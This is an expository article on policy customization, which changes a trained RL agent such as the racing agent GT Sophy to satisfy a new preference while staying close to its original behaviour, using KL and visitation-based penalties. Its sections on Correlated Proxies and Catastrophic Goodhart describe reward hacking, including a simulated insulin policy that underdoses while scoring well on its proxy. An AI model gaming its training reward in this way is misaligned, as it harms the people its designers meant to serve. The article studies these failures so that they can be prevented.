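# Balancing Fidelity to an Existing Policy against New User Preferences when Modifying a Trained Agent

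## What does it mean to change a trained agent while keeping what it already does?

Policy customization is the machine learning problem of changing a trained agent to meet a requirement that was not part of its training, without losing the skill it already has. GT Sophy, for example, is a skilled agent that Sony AI built to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts repeatedly and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned a high score. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report that four copies of GT Sophy beat a team of four top human players by 104 points to 52.

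GT Sophy also cuts across the grass. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted about 93 time steps off the course in a lap of just under two minutes, or roughly 8% of the lap at ten steps a second. The short cut works because the agent can hold the car steady on simulated grass. On a real circuit, the grip of grass and tyres changes with conditions, so the same short cut would be dangerous. The researchers therefore wanted an agent that stays on the course and still drives at a champion's level.

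The agent's training score already penalised time spent off the course, and the penalty grew with speed. But the game counts a car as off course only when three or more tyres are out of bounds, and it often counts kerbs and tarmac beyond the track edge as in bounds. The user's standard is stricter than the one used in training.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The *state* s is the information the agent acts on at a given moment. For GT Sophy, it includes the car's velocity, the load on each tyre and the shape of the next six seconds of track. The *action* a is what the agent does, which for GT Sophy is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle and brake and one for steering. The *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, or the probability density when actions vary continuously. GT Sophy's network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve over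 the two numbers, which is then squashed to fit their range.

After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a *reward* r(s,a). GT Sophy gained reward for progress along the centre line and for overtaking, and lost it for collisions, wall contact and leaving the course. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

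Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This is the *discounted return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Wurman and colleagues set γ to 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds ahead counted for about 35% of an immediate one.

The *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy from then on:

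Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. The reward covers a single step, while Q also covers what the step leads to. A corner cut may gain three metres now and leave the car badly placed for the next bend; only Q includes the bend.

### The maximum-entropy policy

An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Such a policy doesn't show how much worse the second-best action is. Most work on policy customization therefore starts from a different kind of optimum. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) defines it in the form that later papers use. At every step the agent receives its reward plus α·H, where H is the entropy of its action probabilities (−Σ π log π, a measure of how spread out they are) and the *temperature* α sets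 the weight given to entropy. Future entropy counts too, so the best policy also heads for states where several good actions remain open.

With this bonus in the sum, V and Q become the *soft value* and the *soft Q-function*, and the optimal policy has a closed form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions, or the integral for continuous actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The soft value is V(s) = α log Z(s).

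Suppose an agent at a corner has two actions, *cut* with a soft Q-value of 10 and *stay* with 9. At α = 1, the odds of cutting are e¹ to 1, so the agent cuts 73% of the time and stays on the track 27% of the time. Raising α to 5 makes the split 55 to 45, and lowering it to 0.5 makes it 88 to 12. At α = 0.1 the agent almost always cuts, and as α falls towards zero, the policy approaches the ordinary one that always takes the best action.

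The formula also runs backwards, and much of this subject depends on that. Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Someone who sees only the 73 and the 27, and knows that α is 1, can work out that cutting is worth one point more than staying. They can't tell what the absolute values are, since 110 and 109 would produce the same split. Without α, they wouldn't know the size of the gap either.

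All of this assumes that the policy is a maximum-entropy optimum, which is only roughly true of trained policies. GT Sophy is fairly close to this kind of policy because it was trained with a variant of soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, with α set to 0.01. To save computation, though, the developers added the entropy bonus only at the last step of each multi-step update. For policies that imitate people, the assumption is a modelling choice, and it is appealing because it allows for the demonstrators' mistakes.

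### The problem stated formally

Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, gave policy customization its name and its formal statement. The starting point is a *reference policy* π, a maximum-entropy policy for some *original reward* r. The user's requirement takes the form of an *add-on reward* r_R. The task is to find the maximum-entropy policy for the same states, actions and transitions under the reward

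ωr + r_R

where the weight ω sets how much the original task counts. The result is the *customized policy*, with its own temperature α̂. In the racing case r_R was zero while the car's distance from the centre of the course stayed within a bound taken from the course width, and beyond that it was a penalty, multiplied by a million, that grew with the square of the distance.

The corner example shows what ω does. Suppose the corner is the whole task, so that 10 and 9 are the rewards for cutting and staying, and the user attaches a penalty of 2 to cutting. With ω = 1 and α̂ = 1, the totals are 8 for cutting and 9 for staying, so the old split reverses and the agent stays on the track 73% of the time. With the same penalty but ω = 3, the totals are 28 and 27, and the agent goes on cutting as before. Both results depend on the original rewards only through their one-point gap, which can be computed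 from the old probabilities. Extending this method to tasks with many steps requires a derivation, which Li and colleagues provide under the name residual Q-learning.

Later papers keep the formulation with small changes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses the same weighted sum. *MEReQ* (2024) drops ω and treats r_R as initially unknown, inferring it from the moments when a person steps in to correct the agent.

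A weighted sum penalizes violations but doesn't forbid them, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its original performance. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to run forwards, then added a reward for moving sideways. As a benchmark for the best achievable result, they trained a policy directly on both rewards. It scored 3,543 on the original task, compared with 4,581 for the reference policy. This policy lost about a quarter of the original performance but did better on the combined reward.

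### Why the obvious remedies fall short

If the original reward is available, one can add r_R to it and train a new agent from scratch. This addresses the stated problem but can take a lot of training. GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving in its time-trial training, and a user with a new preference every month would need a similar amount every month. The new agent may also differ from the old one in ways nobody asked for. Wurman and colleagues found that even after lap times stopped improving, further training kept producing policies slightly better at one manoeuvre and slightly worse at another. They chose which policy to race using tournaments, a review committee and test drivers' reports, and a new training run would require the same selection again. Without the original reward, nobody can compute the sum to train on. One could first try to infer r from recorded behaviour,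 but Li and colleagues point out that the usual methods must learn a reward and a policy jointly, which can work less well than plain imitation.

The easier alternative is to continue training the existing network on r_R alone. In the racing case, a car can easily maximize r_R by standing still, because it then never leaves the course. The network starts with the old skill, but nothing in the new objective preserves it.

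In their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues measured the damage. Their reference policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored 5,896.5 on running. The new preference was to keep the angle of one hind-leg joint small, as an owner might want after a motor fault. After five million steps of training on that preference alone, the penalty for the joint angle had fallen from 539.8 to 163.7, but the running score had dropped to −1,150.2. The running score is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a negative score means the robot no longer moved forward fast enough to offset that penalty. Training only on a new preference left Ant with 16% of its original score, and Hopper, a one-legged robot that the researchers wanted to jump higher, with 60%. The loss probably depends on how much of the old behaviour the new reward also requires; Hopper, for example, still has to stay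 upright to jump high. In all three cases, the average combined score ended below that of the reference policy, although Ant's scores varied widely between episodes.

### What the modifier has to work with

How one can solve the problem depends on what the person making the change has access to.

| Kind of access | What it makes possible | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | Training directly on ωr + r_R | Nobody wrote one down, or the developer keeps it private |
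| Training data | Repeating the old training, or mixing old examples into the new | It is private, or nobody stored it |
| Value function | Judging the long-run effect of an action on the old task | The training method produced none, or the developer kept it |
| Action probabilities | Reading how strongly the reference policy prefers one action to another | The interface returns only the chosen action |
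| Network weights | Continuing training from the old agent | The agent runs on someone else's server |
| Environment, or a dynamics model that predicts the next state | Trying out changed behaviour, for real or in simulation | Trials are slow or dangerous, or the simulator is closed |

The top three rows are often empty together, and imitation learning is the clearest reason. Developers use it where a reward is hard to write, as with human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to recorded state-action pairs without using a reward or a value function. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes a way to extract the missing Q-values from a cloned policy afterwards, and the method worked well in the paper's tests with or without the old training data.

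Released models are another case, since a developer may publish a language model's weights without the data or reward used to train it. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues treats the fine-tuning of language models as policy customization with an unknown original reward. In robotics, the method in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) keeps the base policy frozen and uses none of its training data. It learns from about 500 to 600 new transitions collected during successful runs on the robot. The researchers chose to work without the original data, since they had trained the base policies themselves.

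Outside researchers usually get access to only some parts of a proprietary agent. For GT Sophy, Wang and colleagues received the policy network but not the *critic*, the network that estimates Q-values. Even a complete critic would have been of limited use, because it estimates returns under the original reward and the customized agent pursues a different one. Wurman and colleagues published the form of the original reward. There was no fixed dataset to share, since the agent generates its own data each time it trains. The commercial game has no interface for outside agents, but the studio opened one to a small number of research groups.

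Among the remaining rows, action probabilities matter most for what follows. Residual Q-learning and its successors need log π(a|s), so an interface that returns only an action is not enough for them. Some other methods do not require action probabilities. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) assumes only a baseline policy that the learner can query at every time step, and residual reinforcement learning, an older approach, adds a learned correction to whatever action the baseline returns.

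### Two meanings of fidelity

"Keeping what the agent already does" can mean that the customized policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state that are similar to the original policy's, or that it performs as well as before on the original task. We call both *fidelity* and specify which one we mean where the difference matters.

A policy can easily meet one standard of fidelity without meeting the other. A racing policy can match the old one at 99% of moments and still fail because it brakes too late at a critical one. Li and colleagues note that closeness in probability does not by itself mean that the original task gets done. An agent can also behave in a visibly different way and remain largely faithful by the performance standard, as in one of their experiments, which added a preference for the rightmost lane to a simulated car on a three-lane highway. On a scale from 0 (always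 leftmost) to 1 (always rightmost), the car's average position moved from 0.46 to 0.97. The share of drives without a collision barely changed, from 97.22% to 97.19%, and the original reward fell by about 5%.

Li and colleagues judged fidelity by performance, using the original reward and the success rate. This seems reasonable for lane-keeping or parking. It fits less well with one of their own motives, preserving the human-like character of a policy that imitates people, because a car can lose that character and still arrive safely. This standard also requires a measure of performance. Wang and colleagues used lap time as a substitute for the original reward with GT Sophy, but a user who has neither the reward nor a substitute can only compare the action probabilities of the original and modified policies.

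## How is distance from the original behaviour measured?

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual way to express the difference between two policies' action probabilities as a single number. It is mathematically convenient, but it can be a poor match for a person's judgement of how much the behaviour has changed.

### KL divergence in a single state

For a reference policy π and a customized policy π̂, the divergence in state s is

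KL(π̂‖π) = Σ π̂(a|s) · log[π̂(a|s) / π(a|s)]

where the sum runs over all actions, and an integral replaces it when actions vary continuously. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The result is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. It also has an interpretation as evidence: if the customized policy is acting, the divergence is the average amount of evidence each action gives an observer that the reference policy isn't the one acting.

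KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies because it averages over the actions of the policy written first. KL(π̂‖π), the new-from-old direction, is large when the customized policy often takes actions the reference almost never takes. KL(π‖π̂), the old-from-new direction, is large when the customized policy has dropped actions the reference takes. Papers on language models call the new-from-old direction *reverse* KL and the other *forward* KL.

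The corner-cutting agent stays on the track 27% of the time. If the customized agent always stays, the new-from-old divergence is log(1/0.27), or 1.31 nats. The old-from-new divergence is infinite, because the original agent sometimes cuts the corner and the new policy gives that action probability zero. A user who wants to forbid something the agent currently does therefore needs the new-from-old direction.

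That direction of the KL divergence also heavily penalises making unfamiliar actions more likely. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 nats, roughly 400 times as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard this as the safety benefit of the KL penalty, because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely.

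### From one state to a whole trajectory

An agent's run through its environment, or *trajectory*, has a probability made up of alternating factors:

P(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

The customized policy acts in the same environment, so its trajectory probability P̂(τ) contains the same starting and transition factors. They cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

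log[P̂(τ)/P(τ)] = Σₜ log[π̂(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Averaging over the trajectories that the customized policy produces gives

KL(P̂‖P) = E[Σₜ KL(π̂(·|sₜ)‖π(·|sₜ))]

This is the *chain rule* for KL divergence. With it, one can measure the distance between whole courses of behaviour without a dynamics model, using only recorded runs of the customized agent and the action probabilities of both policies.

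The sum includes only states that the customized agent visits. If a car now keeps clear of the grass, the sum leaves out how differently it would drive there. The sum also grows with the length of the run, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is a total or an average per step. Training objectives often discount the later terms too.

### The reference policy's randomness sets the scale

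Many agents with continuous actions choose from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with centre μ and spread σ. If the two policies have the same spread and their centres differ by Δμ, the divergence is

KL = (Δμ)² / 2σ²

If a modification moves the mean of a Gaussian steering command by 0.1, the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.5 nats when σ = 0.1 and 50 nats when σ = 0.01. If the original policy is deterministic, any change makes the divergence infinite. The car may follow almost the same line in all three cases.

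A small spread can be informative, as at a bend where the car has little room for error, or it can result from a modelling decision. For their simulated robots, Wang and colleagues used a single spread for all states, which made learning simpler and more stable, though they acknowledge that it makes the policy harder to interpret. As a result, changing a joint command by a given amount incurs the same penalty in a delicate landing as in mid-stride.

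Policies cloned from demonstrations have a more serious problem. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural-network policies to expert behaviour and examined the spread of their action distributions in different states. On a task in which a simulated robot hand opens a door, the spread was fairly small along the demonstrated movements and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The KL penalty was therefore strongest in states where the reference policy had no data and its most likely action was often poor. Because the penalty's gradient grows as 1/σ², where σ is the spread, training was slow and unstable.

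Setting a minimum value for σ would stop the penalty from exploding, but it would still pull the agent towards those poor actions. Rudner and colleagues instead modelled the reference policy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Agents trained with this reference did considerably better on the study's walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

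Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite error. Their reference is an idealized Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to many actions that the person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can adopt those actions with little KL penalty. They prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small, however careful the demonstrator was. The bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. Nobody can run such an imitator, but Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty and found signs of the same effect.

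So the penalty can be far too strong or far too weak in unfamiliar states, depending on how the reference expresses its uncertainty.

A policy that is close to an imitation isn't necessarily close to the person either. Suppose a driver never runs a red light, an imitation does so 0.5% of the time, and the customized policy copies the imitation exactly. The divergence is zero from the customized policy to the imitation and 0.005 nats from the driver to the imitation, but infinite from the customized policy to the driver. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which limits the distance between two points to the sum of their distances from a third.

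### Two changes over a hundred steps

Even with a well-modelled reference, KL divergence can rank changes in the wrong order. Imagine an agent that makes a journey of 100 steps. At step 50 it has two actions, one of which wrecks it for the rest of the journey, and the reference takes that action with probability 0.001. A first modification raises the probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The cost is

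0.5 · log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

A second modification does not change the probability of disaster. At every step, it swaps the probabilities of two equivalent actions, such as two button presses with the same effect, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. Each step adds 0.8 · log 9, or 1.76 nats, of KL divergence, for a total of about 176 nats over the journey. Measured by KL divergence, this harmless change is about 64 times further from the reference than the one that wrecks half the journeys.

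The evidence interpretation explains this because KL divergence measures how detectable a change is, regardless of whether it matters. An observer would recognize the swapped buttons within a few steps but could learn only a little from one risky choice.

The table shows other measures of the same two modifications. *Visits* means the share of the 100 steps that the agent spends in each state or state-action pair.

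| Measure | Disaster raised to 0.5 | Harmless swaps | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, summed over the journey | 2.76 | 176 | Action probabilities |
| Total variation between trajectories | 0.50 | almost 1 | Action probabilities |
| Chi-squared between state-action visits | 127 | 7.1 | Runs of both policies |
| Chi-squared between state visits | 125 | 0 | Runs of both policies |
| Wasserstein distance between actions | Depends on the chosen distance | Depends on the chosen distance | A distance between actions |
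| Distance between weights | Not fixed by behaviour | Not fixed by behaviour | Both networks |
| Wrecked journeys | From 0.1% to 50% | No change | A test of success, and many runs |

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the two policies. It equals the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It never exceeds 1, even for deterministic policies. But it counts a rise from 0% to 1% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the reference never causes. Cohen and colleagues argue that a limit on total variation would do much worse than one on KL, even if the reference imitated a trusted person perfectly.

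*Chi-squared divergence* (χ²) divides each squared difference in probability by the reference's probability, then sums the results. It rises much faster than KL when the new policy favours something the reference rarely does. Like KL, it becomes infinite when the reference's probability is zero.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For two Gaussians of equal spread, it is the distance between their centres, so the steering shift of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 whatever σ is. The measure requires a definition of distance between actions, and nearby actions can have very different results, since a small turn of the wheel matters more beside a wall than on an open straight.

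Distance between network weights can be measured without any states to test on, but it is only loosely related to differences in behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights substantially without changing any actions, while a tiny change to an influential weight can change many actions. The measure makes most sense as a limit on how far the weights can move when the same network is trained further.

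Measuring performance on the original task, as Li and colleagues did, gives the right answer here. But rare failures take many runs to find, because a failure with a probability of 0.001 per journey occurs about once in a thousand journeys.

In real training too, a large KL divergence can accompany either a collapse or an improvement in performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares language models trained with and without a KL penalty, using scores from a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty raised the divergence from 9.2 to 192.6 and cut the win rate against human-written responses from 40.2% to 7.2%. With a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, the model trained without the penalty did better than the one trained with it, even though it was far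 from the reference.

### Comparing where the agent goes

The table is a reason to compare the situations that each policy brings about. A *visitation distribution*, or occupancy measure, is the share of time an agent spends in each state, or taking each action in each state, usually with later steps discounted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies penalties on the χ² divergence between visitation distributions as a protection against *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on its training reward but badly on what its designers wanted.

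One test case is a simulated diabetes patient. The policy controls insulin doses, and its training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy can then give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each dose looks ordinary, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

Their theorem assumes that the training reward R̃, the *proxy*, has a positive correlation r with the true reward R over the states and actions that the reference visits. It also assumes that the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the reference never visits. With each reward's gain over the reference measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the theorem guarantees

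gain in R ≥ (1/r) · [gain in R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

In the proof, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for has variance 1 − r² under the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far that part's average can move when the visitation distribution changes.

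In some environments, no policy can make the theorem's bound positive, even though a better policy exists. The most the theorem can guarantee also shrinks towards zero as r does. In policy customization, a penalty for leaving the course may correlate only weakly with good racing over the reference's own laps, in which case the theorem is little help to a developer who trains on that penalty alone.

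Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can fail when they are based on *f-divergences*, a family of measures built from ratios of probabilities that includes KL and χ². For any such penalty, averaged over time, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

In the construction, the reference policy has a small probability of leaving a good state at each step, and the new policy doubles it. With a discount factor of 0.99, that probability rises from 1% to 2%. The divergence is only 0.004 nats at each step in that state, but the discounted time spent there falls by a third. For an agent that starts in the good state, the discounted sum of the divergences is about 0.13 nats, so the trajectory total reflects more of the change than the average does.

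Their experiments compared the penalties in several simulators. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, unchanged | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
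| KL between state-action visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² between state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| KL between state visits | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 |
| χ² between state visits | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |

The evidence for comparing visits rather than actions is stronger than the evidence for χ² over KL. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, action-level penalties gave almost no improvement on the reference policy, while every visitation penalty gave some. The difference between χ² and KL was usually small, and KL between state visits did best in the pandemic simulator. In the traffic simulator, a χ² penalty on state visits alone nearly wiped out the gain. These results use the best penalty strength for each case, which a user who can't observe the true reward has no direct way to find.

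Visitation penalties are harder to use than action-level ones. There is no formula for the divergence, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. They used its output to estimate the ratio between the two distributions and to compute a penalty in the reward. The discriminator has to keep learning as the new policy changes, and the method requires running both policies in the environment.

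When a language model writes a single response, the visitation KL equals the discounted sum of the action-level KLs, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to it. The extra work of estimating the visitation KL is therefore unnecessary. The two measures differ when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the environment's replies then influence the state.

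### When rare rewards are enormous

A penalty on KL divergence can also fail because of how the reward is distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) define the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. They study the case where U is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value increases.

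They prove that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average training reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct it by choosing a very high reward threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t. These rare high rewards add at least about c to the average.

Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If t is a million and c is 10, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 attempts. The average reward rises by at least 10, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the reference had a light tail, with probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in reward, and the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero.

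"Catastrophic Goodhart" extends the heavy-tailed result from rewards to policies by assuming that transitions are deterministic and that the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits both assumptions, but driving generally doesn't. Under these assumptions, if true utility is light-tailed and errors make the training reward heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high training reward while its true utility ends up no better than the reference policy's. The paper names this outcome after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

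A companion theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without limit if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, the utility has no upper limit, and the training reward has a continuous distribution. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error and the utility are independent in practice.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. If a policy produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 nats and its reward would rise by less than 0.03. The problem cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as many add-on rewards do. GT Sophy's off-course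 penalty, for example, is never above zero.

Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness also affects KL divergence between visitation distributions. But when the reward has finite variance, chi-squared divergence limits the gain in average reward to √χ² standard deviations. In the example with a threshold of a million, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

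### Estimating KL during training

Developers can calculate the KL divergence in a state exactly if the agent has only a few actions or a Gaussian policy. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so developers sample some from the model being trained and use them to estimate the divergence. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio log(π̂/π) for each sampled action.

K1 is correct on average but noisy. In the disaster example, half the samples at step 50 give 6.21 and half give −0.69, although the true value is 2.76 and a divergence can't be negative. A popular alternative, K3, uses ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π/π̂. On the same samples it gives 5.22 or 0.31, which have the same average but vary less. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies Rao-Blackwellization to K1, which replaces part of the random estimate with its exact average.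 The result is still correct on average and never has more variance than K1.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is correct. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two ways of applying the penalty. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss function and differentiate it. They tested both on language models with seven and eight billion parameters that were learning to solve mathematics problems.

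| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss applies no systematic pull towards the reference, whatever the penalty weight. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, uses K3 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that, for each word given the text so far, K3 in the loss has the gradient of the old-from-new divergence. A developer who chose the new-from-old penalty therefore trains with a pull against dropping the reference's habits, which is wrong for a user who wants the model to stop doing something. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, the correct gradient also led to better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. They studied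 sampling from the current model. When the samples come from an older version, none of the four combinations has a correct gradient.

The results for K3 don't carry over to every kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that K3 produced rare, extreme spikes that disrupted training in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. The ratio ρ is an exponential, so it magnifies any instability in the estimated probability of the passage. An estimator called K2, half the squared log-ratio, remained stable in these models. K2 is wrong as a measurement, averaging 9.8 in the disaster example instead of 2.76, but *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that differentiating it gives the correct new-from-old gradient for each word, so it may still be the best quantity to train on.

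## How is the balance between old behaviour and new preference set?

Developers who can measure how far an agent has moved from its original behaviour must still decide how far it may move to satisfy a new preference. Most methods express that decision as a single number, the *penalty weight* β, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. For one-step tasks, a short formula gives the exact effect of β.

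### The best policy for a given penalty weight

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) states the one-step problem in its standard form. In a single state, the new policy π̂ should maximise the average add-on reward minus β times the divergence from the reference:

Σ π̂(a)·r_R(a) − β·KL(π̂‖π)

Because r_R(a) equals β·log exp(r_R(a)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

−β · Σ π̂(a) · log[π̂(a) / (π(a)·exp(r_R(a)/β))]

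The values in the inner denominator don't usually add up to one. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper policy, q(a) = π(a)·exp(r_R(a)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π̂‖q)

Only the last term depends on π̂. It is smallest when π̂ and q agree, so the optimum is

π̂(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(r_R(a)/β)

The new policy multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

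Suppose a delivery agent picks routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user gives B a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. At β = 1, B's probability is multiplied by e, or about 2.72, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55.

| β | A | B | C | KL from the reference (nats) | Nats per extra 0.1 of reward, from the row above |
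|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no change) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.28 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

B's probability is also the average reward here. Each further gain requires more distance than the one before, and the last few percentage points require about ten times as much as the first few.

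A stays seven times as likely as C at every positive β, because the user's reward is the same for both. The agent therefore keeps its old preference where the user has none, which is a useful kind of fidelity. Any action that the reference never takes also stays at zero probability, however large its reward, so a penalty of this kind can make a rare action common but can't introduce a new one.

### A penalty and a limit

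Plotting average reward against distance for every β gives a curve that starts at the reference policy (0 nats, reward 0.2) and ends at always taking B (1.61 nats, reward 1). No policy lies above the curve. Its slope at each point equals β, so at β = 0.25 average reward increases at a rate of 0.25 per nat.

A user could instead set a hard limit and seek the highest reward within 0.47 nats of the reference. This gives the same policy as β = 0.5. If another policy within 0.47 nats had a higher reward, it would also score higher on the penalised objective, but the β = 0.5 policy already maximises that objective. As β falls from infinity towards zero, the distance passes through every value between 0 and 1.61 nats, so each limit in that range has a matching β.

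This argument assumes that the developer can choose any probabilities. A neural network can represent only some policies, so the best attainable pairs may form a curve with a dent in it. The developer can reach points inside the dent by setting a limit, but not by adjusting a penalty weight.

Penalties and limits also have different effects when the strength of the preference changes. Suppose the reward for B drops from 1 to 0.1. With β fixed at 0.25, B's share falls from 93% to 27%. With a limit of 1.27 nats, it stays at 93%, because the agent can use the full limit even for a very weak preference.

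The same difference appears between states. If two junctions both have these three routes, but B is worth 1 at the first and 4 at the second, an agent with β = 1 at both takes B 40% of the time at the first and 93% at the second. A limit of 0.11 nats at each junction gives 40% at both. A limit on the average distance over the two junctions would in effect apply the same β to both again, letting the agent move further from its old behaviour where the user cares more.

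*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) uses a limit in each state and calculates a separate coefficient for each state from an approximation to the divergence. It does this because one limit is "hopefully easier" to pick than one coefficient that suits every state.

### The scale of the reward

The formula depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. A reward of 4 at β = 1 gives the same policy as a reward of 1 at β = 0.25, so a user who rewrites a preference in larger numbers changes the balance just as lowering β would. The factor of a million on the racing penalty, for example, cannot be interpreted without knowing β.

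Training often determines the scale of the reward without anyone choosing it. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) describes how one fixed setting moves policies further in domains where the learned Q-functions are steeper. In the paper's approximation, the divergence from the old policy grows with the square of the slope.

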